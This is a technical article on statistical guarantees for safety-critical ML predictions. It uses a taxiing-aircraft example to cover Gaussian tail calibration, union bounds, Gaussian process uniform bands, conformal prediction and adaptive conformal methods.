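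Redundancy can make extreme tail probabilities unnecessary. In an earlier draft of their paper, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a laser scanner and a pair of cameras that each have a 10⁻⁴ probability of failing to locate an obstacle. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁸. They consider independence plausible for sensor noise but not for predictions of human behaviour, since two predictors would probably miss the same unexpected swerve.

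To check whether a Gaussian is adequate, the engineer can subtract the predicted mean from each test error, divide by the stated σ, and count how many results exceed two, three and four. Among 1,000 independent errors, the expected counts are about 46, 2.7 and 0.06 for a Gaussian, and 49, 12 and 3.6 for a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance. Only the counts beyond three and four would usually distinguish the two distributions. With 100 errors, the expected counts beyond three are 0.3 and 1.2, which are too close to tell the distributions apart.

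She can also check how far out the errors beyond two standard deviations go. Under a Gaussian, 6% of them also exceed three, compared with 24% under the Student t distribution. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) develops a general definition of calibration for extreme outcomes and links it to statistical models of how far values exceed a high threshold. It gives examples where ordinary calibration carries over to the tail and examples where it doesn't. This check is still needed when a model has been trained for the tail, because a scoring rule with extra weight on extreme events doesn't guarantee calibrated tails. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points this out and suggests adding a direct measure of tail miscalibration to the training objective.

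If the tails are heavy, the next step is to repeat the count within each condition. If the errors look Gaussian within each condition, the model needs a better σ for each one. If the tails are still heavy within conditions, it needs a different distribution or a Gaussian wide enough to cover them.

The amount of test data limits how small a violation probability an engineer can support. By the zero-failure rule, supporting a probability of 0.0063% at 95% confidence takes about 47,000 tests with no violations, and supporting 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million. With 10,000 such tests, she can support about 0.03%. Any smaller figure from the Gaussian formula depends on her reasons for believing that the errors are Gaussian.

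## How does the probability for one prediction extend to a region or a mission?

Suppose the second model gives every image a violation probability of 10⁻⁴, and this figure is correct. The probability of at least one violation in a taxi run of 200 images can still be anything from 0.01% to 2%, depending on how the errors on different images are related.

The upper limit comes from the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The sum counts an outcome twice if two of the events happen together, so it can exceed the true probability. For 200 images with a probability of 10⁻⁴ each, the limit is 200 × 10⁻⁴, or 2%.

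| How the violations are related | At least one in 200 images | At least one in 20,000 images | A given block of ten images all violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same run | 2% | Impossible | 0 |
| Independent | 1.98% | 86% | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Same error within each block of ten, blocks independent | 0.20% | 18% | 10⁻⁴ |
| All together or none | 0.01% | 0.01% | 10⁻⁴ |

Whether an assumption is cautious depends on the kind of harm. If a single violation causes harm, independence is almost the worst case for a short run, and assuming that all violations coincide understates the risk by a factor of 200. If the controller can tolerate one bad estimate but not ten in a row, assuming that violations coincide is more cautious, and independence gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low to believe.

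Real errors probably lie between these extremes. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, and in the first taxiing study the misses clustered near the start of one run. But an aircraft also passes through different positions and lighting, so there is no reason to expect the predictions for all 200 images to miss together.

### Every image goes through the same network

Errors can be dependent even when the images are drawn independently, because the engineer is uncertain about the network itself. In the invented example of the first section, she considered three possible failure rates for the network, and her average violation probability was 1.07% per image. Raising 0.9893 to the 200th power gives a 12% probability of a run without violations, but the correct figure was 67%. The 12% figure is wrong because it ignores that the network has the same failure rate, whichever of the three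 it is, on all 200 images.

The multiplication is exact if each factor takes the earlier results into account:

P(all met) = P(first met) × P(second met | first met) × P(third met | first two met) × …

In the example, the violation probability falls from 1.07% for the first image to 0.085% after 200 clean images, because a clean record makes the worst account implausible. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) states the same condition for software that works through a chain of steps. Per-step guarantees can be multiplied only if each one holds given that all the earlier steps succeeded, which an ordinary per-step guarantee does not ensure. If the guarantees don't meet this condition, the engineer can still use the union bound.

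### Dividing a failure budget

Designers often use the union bound in reverse, choosing an acceptable probability of any violation, δ, and dividing it among the predictions. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) does this in a proposed framework for monitoring deployed AI systems. The framework tracks three sources of risk (datasets, hardware and models) over T future steps, each with its own limit at each step. Dividing δ equally among the 3T possible violations gives each a share of δ/(3T). Because the estimated probabilities may be too low by up to a calibration error ε, every estimate must be at most δ/(3T) − ε. The probability of any violation is then at most δ, however the violations depend on each other.

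With δ = 2% and T = 200, there are 600 shares of 0.0033% each. The theorem requires the calibration error ε to be no larger than one share. If ε is 0.1 percentage points, the smallest budget the theorem allows is 60%, and only if every estimated probability is zero. By the zero-failure rule, supporting even one probability of 0.0033% takes about 90,000 tests without a failure. The theorem also requires the estimates to be calibrated given everything the monitor has observed, which is stricter than calibration on average over a test set. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that somebody has to establish this calibration for each deployment. The union bound holds even when violations depend on one another, but it requires much stricter calibration.

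An equal division can also reject a system that meets the total budget. Suppose 180 of the 200 images are clear and 20 are hazy, and the errors are centred Gaussian with a σ of 0.4 m for clear images and 0.6 m for hazy ones. The probability of violating a 2 m bound is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ for a clear image and 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ for a hazy one. Each hazy image exceeds the equal share of 10⁻⁴, but the probabilities for all 200 images sum to 1.7%, which is within the 2% budget. Giving each clear image a share of 10⁻⁶ leaves almost 10⁻³ for each hazy one, and the system passes.

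*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) mentions methods that adjust the shares iteratively to make the union bound less conservative. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) keeps equal shares for part of its budget, which is somewhat conservative but makes the optimisation problem easier. In theory, equal shares also give the highest guaranteed probability of success if the per-step guarantees hold conditionally, so that the engineer may multiply them. But for a 2% budget this raises the guarantee only from 98.00% to 98.02%, which is too little to justify equal shares when some images are harder than others.

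### Why a two-sigma band can miss the function

A region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the engineer can't add up their violation probabilities. A Gaussian process gives her a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every input, and she can draw a band two standard deviations either side of the mean. At any one input, the band contains the function with a probability of 95.45%. The probability that it contains the function at every input at once is lower. For ten inputs different enough that their errors are independent under the model, it is 0.9545¹⁰, or about 63%. For a hundred, it is under 1%. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example, in which ten independent points that are each safe with probability 0.85 are all safe with a probability of only about 0.2.

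Inputs much closer together than the length-scale ℓ have nearly the same error, so they add little risk. For one input variable, a formula by the engineer Stephen Rice makes this precise. Suppose σ is constant, the covariance function is the squared exponential, and the region has length L. The probability that the function leaves a band of ±βσ somewhere is at most

2(1 − Φ(β)) + (L/(πℓ)) exp(−β²/2)

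The first term is the probability of starting outside the band, and the second is the expected number of times the function crosses out of it. A β of 2.9 is enough to contain the whole function with 95% probability when the region is ten length-scales long, 3.6 is enough for 100 length-scales, and 4.2 is enough for 1,000.

The band therefore needs to be only a little wider to cover a much larger region, but only because Gaussian tails fall so fast. For 100 independent inputs and a band of four standard deviations, the probability of at least one error outside the band is 0.6% if the errors are Gaussian, and 30% if they follow the Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom from the previous section.

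With several input variables, simulation is easier. In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the states from which a controller can keep an unknown system out of an unsafe area. The system has two outputs, so the band is an ellipse at each input, and β is its size in standard deviations. They drew 1,000 random functions from a Gaussian process fitted to 100 observations and recorded each function's largest standardised error over a grid of 15,129 inputs. This error stayed below 4.73 for about 90% of the functions, whereas a β of 2.15 would have been enough for 90% at a single input.

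The union bound gives almost the same answer without simulation. Dividing 10% by 15,129 and using the formula for errors in two dimensions gives a β of 4.88. The two values are close because the grid is fairly coarse, with neighbouring states two thirds of a length-scale apart, so errors at different grid points are only moderately correlated. Neither value comes with a guarantee for inputs between the grid points.

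### Bounding the largest deviation

The Borell–TIS inequality, named after four mathematicians, covers a continuous region. Let M be the maximum over the region of a Gaussian process with mean zero, and let s be its largest standard deviation at any input. Then

P(M > E[M] + r) ≤ exp(−r²/(2s²))

The size of the region affects only the expected maximum E[M]. The inequality limits the probability that the maximum exceeds E[M] by a given amount, and this limit is the same as for a single Gaussian quantity exceeding its mean by that amount.

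Oh and colleagues apply this inequality to the standardised errors, for which s is at most 1. With an expected maximum of 4.30 and an allowed failure probability of 10%, β is 4.30 + √(2 ln 10) = 6.45. This is very cautious, since the band contained 99.7% of the random functions even when they aimed for 50% coverage. The inequality allows the maximum to vary with a standard deviation of 1, but its actual standard deviation was 0.32. With the wider band, the method identified 63% of the truly safe states, compared with 75% for the band based on simulation. They also estimated the expected maximum on the grid, so the value of 6.45 doesn't strictly have the inequality's guarantee over the continuous domain.

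Cardelli and colleagues bound the expected maximum mathematically. They take an input x*, a small box of inputs around it and an allowed change δ, and ask how likely it is that the function is more than δ lower somewhere in the box than at x*. Their answer is

P ≤ exp(−η²/(2ξ)), with η = δ − m − D

where m is the largest drop in the predicted mean, ξ is the largest variance of the difference, and D is an upper bound on the expected maximum of the random part. D comes from Dudley's entropy integral, which measures how many distinct inputs the box effectively contains. It treats two inputs as close if the function's values there are unlikely to differ much. The theorem applies only when η is positive.

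Suppose δ is 2 m, the mean drops by at most 0.5 m, D is 0.6 m and the difference has a standard deviation of at most 0.25 m. Then η is 0.9 m and the probability is at most 0.15%. For a single input with the same mean and standard deviation, the limit would be six standard deviations away, and the probability of crossing it would be about one in a billion.

This theorem concerns stability rather than accuracy. A network that is wrong by 5 m on every image in the box has a perfectly stable error. To bound the error itself, an engineer can model it with a Gaussian process and compare it with zero instead of with its value at x*. Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, derive the version of the inequality for comparing the function with a constant such as zero. That version gives a probability for the region event.

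In a small regression problem, Cardelli and colleagues compared their bound with 10,000 random functions evaluated at 2,025 points around an input. The bound was tighter where the mean and variance were nearly flat than where the mean changed quickly. This sampling can only understate the risk, because a function may peak between the points. It is also infeasible for images, since giving just ten pixels five possible values each produces almost ten million images. Cardelli and colleagues therefore used the bound alone to study patches of pixels in handwritten digits.

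### When predictions become inputs

The second taxiing study predicted the aircraft's position two seconds ahead in six steps, each starting from the result of the one before. If the model is a Gaussian process, the first prediction is Gaussian but later ones generally are not, because their inputs are uncertain and a nonlinear function turns a Gaussian input into a non-Gaussian output. The most common remedy, moment matching, replaces the output at each step with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

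Polymenakos and colleagues constructed a case where this fails. Values between −1 and 1 shrink towards zero at each step, and values outside that range stay fixed. If the starting value has mean zero and variance 0.6, about 20% of trajectories start outside the range and never move. The matched Gaussian still narrows at every step, until its two-sigma band excludes all of these fixed trajectories.

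Their own method carries intervals forward. Let eₜ be the distance between the true and predicted states at step t, and Kₜ the half-width of the interval around the prediction. The state can be outside its interval at step t + 1 in two ways. It may already have been outside at step t, or it may have been inside and then jumped out. This gives

P(eₜ₊₁ > Kₜ₊₁) ≤ S × P(eₜ ≤ Kₜ) + P(eₜ > Kₜ)

where S is the probability that at least one starting point in the current interval leads outside the next one. S is a probability about the maximum of a Gaussian process, so the inequality of Cardelli and colleagues supplies an upper limit for it.

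Polymenakos and colleagues state their guarantee for each time step separately, which is weaker than a guarantee for the whole trajectory. The same quantities can also bound the probability for the whole trajectory. A trajectory that starts inside its interval can only get outside by jumping out at some step. By the union bound, the probability that a trajectory is ever outside is therefore at most the probability that it starts outside plus the sum of the S values.

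In a test of the method on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the 90% interval for the car's position widened from ±0.020 to ±0.225 over a sequence of five actions, and the interval for its velocity widened from ±0.020 to ±0.595. Of 1,000 simulated trajectories, 91.6% stayed within the intervals. In further tests on six simple control problems, the violation rates ranged from 3.5% to 9.6%, against an allowed 10%. These rates are close to the limit, considering that the method deliberately overestimates the risk. Errors in the fitted Gaussian process may have reduced the margin, since the theorem assumes that the true system is a random draw from that process.

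### A band for one fixed function

A frequentist treats the function as fixed and unknown. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every input x

where μ and σ come from an ordinary Gaussian process fitted to noisy data, and

β = B + R√(ln det(K + λ̄I) − 2 ln δ)

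R limits the size of the noise (for Gaussian noise, it is the standard deviation). K holds the covariances between the training inputs, and λ̄ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance used in the fit. The determinant grows with the number and variety of the training inputs. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how large the function is and how quickly it changes relative to the covariance function.

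Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1 m and the network's error changes from +0.5 m on one image to −0.5 m on another. The norm is at least 0.85 if the images are 1.55 length-scales apart, and at least 2.24 if they are 0.46 length-scales apart. Data can give a lower bound on the norm but not an upper bound, because the error could have a narrow spike between any two training images. The engineer has to supply the upper bound, B, from other knowledge, and Fiedler and colleagues leave a systematic way of doing this to future work.

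The probability 1 − δ is a confidence level in Neyman's sense. It is how often the band would contain the whole function if the same function were measured repeatedly with fresh noise. Fiedler and colleagues contrast this with Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), whose probabilistic setting requires a different interpretation of the guarantee. Oh and colleagues also use a Gaussian process prior, and their probability is over the functions that remain plausible given the data.

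| | Oh and colleagues | Fiedler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is random | The function | The noise in the data |
| What the engineer must supply | The covariance function and its settings | The covariance function and its settings, B and R |
| β for 90% | 4.73 (grid) or 6.45 (Borell–TIS) | 4.20 |
| β for 99.9% | 5.63 (grid) or 8.02 (Borell–TIS) | 4.67 |

The values of β come from different problems, so they don't show which approach gives narrower bands. The two assumptions are also incompatible, so an engineer can't use one to justify the guarantee that depends on the other. For the usual covariance functions, a function drawn from the Gaussian process has an infinite norm with probability one, so no finite B would be valid for it.

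Fiedler and colleagues tested their band on 50 invented functions, with 10,000 noisy data sets for each. When the covariance function was right, the band contained the whole function every time, even at a permitted failure rate (δ) of 10%. They then fitted a model with a length-scale of 0.5 to functions whose true length-scale was 0.2. The band failed more often than the permitted 10% for 2 of the 50 functions, and more often than a permitted 0.01% for 13. A length-scale that is too short does not invalidate the guarantee, because the band then allows for rougher functions than necessary. They found no excess failures when they generated the test functions by a simpler method, so a successful test can be misleading.

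They also derived a version that allows for a wrong covariance function. Its band contained every function in every test, but its average width was about 95. The band adds no information, because the functions had a norm of 2 and the prior standard deviation was 1, which already implies that their values lie between −2 and 2.

Control engineers often avoid these difficulties by choosing a constant β themselves. Earlier rigorous formulas gave values too large to use, and a smaller constant may work well in practice. But Fiedler and colleagues point out that this choice loses every guarantee derived from the theorem, including that the controller stays within its safety limits. The constant also doesn't correspond to any physical property an engineer could check, whereas B and R at least have definite meanings.

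If a valid band exists, the network meets the bound at every point in the region where |μ(x)| + βσ(x) ≤ b. Fiedler and colleagues obtained a β of 4.45 for 99%. With that β and a predicted mean of zero, σ can be at most 0.45 m for a 2 m bound, compared with 0.78 m for a single image and a Gaussian error. But the guarantee does not weaken as the mission gets longer, because a band that contains the function contains it for any number of images from the region.

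This covers only the underlying function. If the network's errors also scatter between images that look alike to the second model, each new image adds another chance of a violation. Suppose the scatter is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the engineer allows this scatter a 1% failure probability over 200 images. By the union bound, she must set aside 4.06 standard deviations, or 0.81 m, for it. That leaves 1.19 m for the band, so σ for the underlying function can be at most 0.27 m.

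### Assuming that the uncertainty is correct

Some safety theorems avoid both B and the prior by assuming that the model's probabilities are right. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024) studies how to experiment on a machine without damaging it, for example by driving the pressure in a fluid system too high. A Gaussian process predicts a safety value for each point of a planned sequence of inputs, and the algorithm runs the sequence only if all its values are safe with probability above 1 − α. It calculates this probability from the joint Gaussian distribution, which accounts for the dependence between points in the sequence. For N sequences, Zimmer and colleagues use the union bound and set α = δ/N, where δ is the total failure probability. With 100 sequences and δ = 5%, α is 0.05%.

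The theorem assumes that intervals of every width contain the true safety value exactly as often as a Gaussian implies. At an α of 0.05%, this requires the Gaussian tail to be accurate beyond three standard deviations, where Papadopoulos and Cheng and colleagues found large errors. The assumption as stated also applies to each point separately, but the probability for a sequence depends on the joint distribution, so a model can satisfy the assumption at every point and still misestimate how often points fail together.

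The algorithm makes the assumption harder to satisfy because it searches for the most informative sequence that passes its safety check. Such sequences tend to lie where the model is uncertain and only just predicts safety. Among them, the algorithm may favour those whose risk the model underestimates, since the check rejects those whose risk it overestimates. A model calibrated on average over all sequences could then be overconfident about the selected ones. Zimmer and colleagues describe the theorem as a useful rule of thumb for choosing α, and it can support no more than that until someone has tested the model's probabilities on the sequences the algorithm selects.

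## Can the probability be bounded without assuming a distribution?

An engineer can bound the violation probability without assuming that the errors follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution, if new images come from the same source as her test images. The method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). It assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that the test errors and the next error are equally likely to arrive in any order. Images drawn independently from the same conditions satisfy this assumption. The resulting probability is an average over images, so it gives little information about any particular one.

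### Ranking the next error

The simplest version is split conformal prediction:

1. Set aside n images with known true positions that played no part in training. These are the calibration images.
2. Calculate the size of the network's error on each one and sort the results from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a miss rate α and find the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the list, rounding up. Call its size q.
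4. For a new image, report the network's estimate plus or minus q.

With 999 calibration images and a miss rate of 1%, q is the 990th smallest error. The new image's error brings the total to 1,000 and is equally likely to have any rank. It exceeds q only if it is among the ten largest, which happens with probability 1%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general proof, which doesn't depend on how the network works or on the shape of the error distribution.

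In *Green SARC*, Besanson (2026) compared this method with a Gaussian one in software that limits spending by AI agents. On real usage records, Gaussian limits meant to hold 95% of the time held 92% of the time, and conformal limits held 95.2%.

### Fixing the bound and asking for the probability

A safety requirement specifies the bound b, so the engineer has to run the calculation in reverse. If k of the n calibration errors exceed b, her estimate of the violation probability is

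(k + 1)/(n + 1)

The added 1 allows for the new error, which might also exceed b. With 4 of 999 errors above the bound, the estimate is 0.5%.

If the true violation probability is p, the average count is np, so the average estimate is (np + 1)/(n + 1) = p + (1 − p)/(n + 1), slightly more than p. The estimate is therefore conservative on average over calibration sets, but it can be too low for the set she has. An upper confidence limit, found by the same reasoning as in the 59-test example, guards against this. For 4 violations in 999 tests, the 95% limit is about 0.9%.

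| Calculation | Result for 4 of 999 | Guarantee | How often it is too low if the true rate is 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (k + 1)/(n + 1) | 0.5% | At least the true rate on average | 31% of calibration sets |
| 95% upper confidence limit | 0.9% | At least the true rate for 95% of calibration sets | 4% of calibration sets |

*Prediction error quantification through probabilistic scaling* (Mirasierra, Mammarella and colleagues, 2022) uses the same binomial calculation to find an error bound for a chosen violation rate. For a 5% rate and a one-in-a-million chance of a mistaken claim, it takes the 51st largest of 2,065 errors as the bound. To choose among several models tested on the same data, it divides the permitted chance of a mistaken claim by the number of models. If the engineer tests 20 networks on the same 999 images and picks one with four violations, her 95% limit on the violation rate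 rises from 0.9% to about 1.35%.

### Inverse conformal prediction

In *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023) developed the reversed calculation into an algorithm called InvCP. For a given input, it finds the widest conformal interval that fits inside the error bound and records that interval's miss rate. It then averages these miss rates over a further set of inputs, whose true values aren't needed.

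Their theorem states that, with split conformal prediction, the true violation probability is at most the expected value of this average. With the jackknife+, which trains one model per data point, leaving that point out, the theorem guarantees only that the true probability is at most twice the expected value.

Singh and colleagues also report an error in JAW, an earlier method by Prinster, Liu and Saria. JAW took the miss rate calculated from one calibration set at one input as a limit on the violation probability for that set and input. But conformal coverage is an average over calibration sets and inputs, so a result of 0.5% from one calibration set doesn't prove that the network's violation rate is at most 0.5%, let alone its violation probability on a particular foggy image. With a fixed bound and unchanged conditions, JAW and InvCP give the same number, so the correction changes only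 what the engineer may claim about it.

InvCP has two problems of its own. For a fixed bound, Singh and colleagues give the estimate as k/(n + 1), without adding 1 to k. That would give 0.4% in the example, and on average it is slightly below the true rate. More seriously, their theorem can fail when the bound varies with the input, although they state it for that case. Suppose half the inputs have a bound of 4 m and errors near 1 m, and the other half have a bound of 2 m and errors near 3 m. Every input in the second half violates its bound, so the true violation probability is 50%. But none of the calibration errors exceed 4 m and half exceed 2 m, so InvCP averages 0% and 50% and reports about 25%.

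The engineer can avoid this by checking each calibration error against its own bound. Half of the errors exceed their bounds, so (k + 1)/(n + 1) gives about 50%. Singh and colleagues tried a varying bound, set at 17.5% of the prediction, and found that it performed similarly to a fixed one, so the failure may be small in practice.

Their main experiments used simulated data sets of 100 to 1,000 cases, with 100 random splits into training and test data. The bound was ±10 and the noise had a standard deviation of 5, so even a perfect model would violate the bound 4.6% of the time. The four models had root-mean-square errors between 5.4 and 10.5. On average, InvCP overstated the violation probability for every model and sample size. The jackknife+ came closest to the true value. The split method varied more between trials because it uses only part of the data for fitting and the rest for calibration.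 These results support InvCP for violation probabilities of about 5% or more, but the experiments didn't cover rare violations.

*An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same approach overstates the risk in classification so much that the result is usually inaccurate.

### Choosing the level after seeing the data

Standard conformal prediction requires the engineer to choose the miss rate in advance. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 remove this requirement with e-values, which are non-negative random variables whose expected value is at most 1. One example is the size of the new error divided by the average size of all n + 1 errors. Under exchangeability, this ratio has an expected value of exactly 1.

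*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses such ratios to give a guarantee for a stated miss rate α̃ that may depend on the data:

E[1{miss}/α̃] ≤ 1

Here 1{miss} is 1 if the interval misses the true value and 0 otherwise. A miss at a stated rate of 1% adds 100 to the sum being averaged, while a miss at 50% adds 2, so the guarantee heavily penalises confident mistakes. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that standard conformal methods can't provide this guarantee.

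Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications*, apply the idea to problems where the size of the prediction set is limited. For example, a base station may be able to serve only a small area, and its operator wants the probability that a user is outside it. In the taxiing example, their basic estimate for a bound b would be

(Σ|eᵢ| + b)/((n + 1)b)

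This can be very pessimistic. For Gaussian errors with a σ of 0.5 m and a bound of 2 m, it gives a violation probability of about 20%, but the true value is 0.0063%. A refinement replaces each calibration error that violates its bound with the bound itself, and all other errors with zero. For a fixed bound, the result is again (k + 1)/(n + 1).

The e-value guarantee can hold even when the reported probabilities are too low on average. In the example with bounds of 4 m and 2 m, the refined method reports about 25% for the first half of the inputs and 50% for the second. The average is 37.5%, but the true rate is 50%. The guarantee still holds because half the inputs violate their bounds and each violation contributes 1/0.5 = 2, for an average of 1. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, acknowledge that their statement about average coverage relies on an approximation,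 which works well when the stated miss rates vary little. They also point out that counting misses is enough if the size of the prediction set is fixed in advance.

If the engineer chooses b after looking at the calibration errors, she needs a limit that holds for every b at once. Su and colleagues describe one such limit, which adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed share of violations, where n is the number of calibration errors and δ is the permitted chance of a mistaken claim. With 4 violations among 999 errors and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.4% + 4.3% = 4.7%, about five times the 0.9% limit for a bound fixed in advance. Su and colleagues use a tighter limit in their own method.

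### Conformal predictive distributions

Vovk and colleagues extended conformal prediction from intervals to whole distributions. In the split version, the engineer keeps the sign of each calibration error. The predicted probability that the next error is at most t is

Q(t) = (number of calibration errors ≤ t, plus U)/(n + 1)

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. The next error is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps between the sorted calibration errors, and U spreads it evenly within the gap. The PIT value of the next error is therefore exactly uniform, whatever the true distribution. This is a frequentist property because it holds over repeated calibration sets and new images.

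Suppose three of the four errors outside ±2 m are above 2 m and one is below −2 m. Then Q(2) is (996 + U)/1,000 and Q(−2) is (1 + U)/1,000. The probability of an error between −2 m and 2 m is the difference, 99.5%, so the violation probability is again 0.5%.

This version predicts the same error distribution for every image. To make the distribution depend on the image, the engineer can divide each calibration error by the σ that her Gaussian process gave for that image, then multiply the results by the new image's σ. The ranks then replace the Gaussian shape, and the Gaussian process supplies only the scale. However, the limit on the standardised error, b/σ, now varies between images, so the stated violation probabilities can be too low on average for the same reason as in InvCP. The PIT values remain uniform, but Pion and Vazquez showed with their constant-function example that this can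 be true even of absurd predictions.

### No useful guarantee for each image

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that no amount of data makes it possible, in a useful sense, to find the violation probability for each image without any assumptions. Let the label be 1 if the error exceeds b and 0 otherwise. Barber considers methods that give an interval for the probability that the label is 1 at each new input. For every possible distribution of the data, the interval must contain the true probability 95% of the time, averaged over inputs.

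If the true violation probability is the same for every image, Barber's formula gives a minimum average length for these intervals that holds no matter how many images the engineer tests.

| True violation probability for every image | Minimum average length of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 1 percentage point |
| 1% | 10 percentage points |
| 5% | 50 percentage points |
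| 10% | 75 percentage points |

The intervals have to be this long because the engineer almost never sees the same image twice. If 0.1% of her images violate the bound, every image might have a violation probability of 0.1%. But the probability might also be 1.5% for one image in 15 and zero for the rest. Her data would look the same in both cases if those images were scattered with no pattern. An interval that never reached 1.5% would be wrong for 6.7% of images, more than the permitted 5%. In the extreme case, one image in 1,000 always violates the bound and the others never do. The taxiing network may be close to this case because it is deterministic.

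Barber also summarises earlier results, by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, showing that without assumptions, no prediction interval of finite length can guarantee its coverage at every input. The impossibility no longer holds if the engineer assumes that similar images have similar violation probabilities and specifies how similar. The length-scale of a Gaussian process is an assumption of this kind.

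An engineer can still get a guarantee for a large group chosen in advance, such as foggy images, by calculating (k + 1)/(n + 1) from that group alone, where n is the number of calibration images in the group and k is the number that violate the error bound. The group needs enough calibration images because the estimate can never be lower than 1/(n + 1). If none violate the bound, 99 foggy images give an estimate of 1%, and reaching 0.01% requires 9,999.

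Successive images from one taxi run are usually not exchangeable with an image from a new run, but the engineer can treat each whole run as one case. If she records the largest error from each of 99 runs and two of them exceed 2 m, the estimated probability that the next run contains a violation is 3/100. This estimate is for the mission event, and it allows for any dependence between errors within a run. However, the smallest probability this method can give with 99 runs is 1%, even if each run has 200 images and the data include 19,800 errors.

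### Reweighting for new conditions

If the mix of conditions changes, the engineer can give more weight to calibration images that are more common in use. Each image's weight is its probability density in use divided by its density in the calibration data.

Suppose the model violates the bound on nine of 900 clear calibration images and 19 of 100 foggy ones. Without weights, the estimate is 29/1,001, or 2.9%. If half the images in use are foggy, each foggy image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each clear one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weighted estimate is about 10%, which matches the average of the clear and foggy violation rates, 1% and 19%. The weights also raise the smallest probability the method can report for a new foggy image from 0.1% to 0.5%, because the allowance for the new image now has a weight of 5 instead of 1.

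Singh and colleagues tested this by progressively strengthening the shift in their simulated data. Under strong shift, only the weighted methods remained conservative on average, though their estimates varied widely between trials. The unweighted methods understated the violation probability.

The method assumes the exact weights are known, but the engineer has to estimate them, and mistakes in the weights can make the result too low. Weights also can't help if the calibration set contains no fog. The method also requires the distribution of errors for a given image to stay the same. If the reference equipment or the network changes, so that similar images now produce larger errors, reweighting the old images won't reveal the change.

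### Adjusting the limit during use

Some methods avoid assuming exchangeability over time by changing the limit as errors arrive. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) does this for robots that plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the state of the scene, in compressed form, after each action. After each step, a second network infers the actual state from the robot's sensors, and the error is the distance between the predicted and inferred states. The robot then considers every state within a certain radius of the next prediction and judges its proposed action by the least safe of them.

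Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. Let α be the target share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius, and let err be 1 after such a step and 0 otherwise. The working miss rate then changes according to

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

In the simulations, α was 20% and λ was 0.05. The working miss rate fell by four percentage points after each excessive error, which tends to enlarge the radius, and rose by one point after each acceptable error. These changes cancel if one step in five has an excessive error. This long-run balance requires no assumption about where the errors come from.

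Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because very distant states may be physically meaningless. They set the cap using 100 calibration trajectories in the simulated robot-arm task, which brings back exchangeability, now between whole trajectories. With their settings, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 95% that the share of steps with excessive errors in a new trajectory of T steps is at most

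0.20 + 0.10 + 17/T

For 100 steps, this is 47%, and for 24 steps or fewer it is over 100%. The 95% is an average over trajectories and calibration sets, and the share is an average over the steps of one trajectory. The theorem therefore doesn't bound the probability of an excessive error at any particular step, and all the excessive errors could occur just before a collision.

The method nevertheless performed well in tests. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors in an ensemble kept agreeing although they were wrong, so a safety filter that relied on their disagreement failed to prevent a crash. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the growing prediction error and steered the car away. Cao and Bansal also compared four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were delayed,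 their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

Cao and Bansal state that their filter reacts to errors after they occur and gives no formal guarantee of safety. They add that the filter can break exchangeability, because its recovery actions may be absent from the calibration trajectories. The taxiing aircraft couldn't adjust its limit this way, because it has no independent measurement of its true position during normal operation.

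## How can an approximate distribution be used in a safety argument?

A calculated violation probability applies only if the assumptions behind it hold. For a Gaussian calculation, these include the shape of the distribution, the stated σ, the resemblance between test images and new ones, and the correctness of the code. Let A be the event that all of them hold. Then

P(violation) = P(violation | A) P(A) + P(violation | not A) P(not A)

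Neither P(A) nor P(violation | not A) can exceed 1, so

P(violation) ≤ P(violation | A) + P(not A)

Suppose the formula gives a violation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that some assumption is false. Without further argument, she can claim only that the violation probability is at most about 1%, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Reducing the calculated figure to 10⁻⁹ would barely change this bound.

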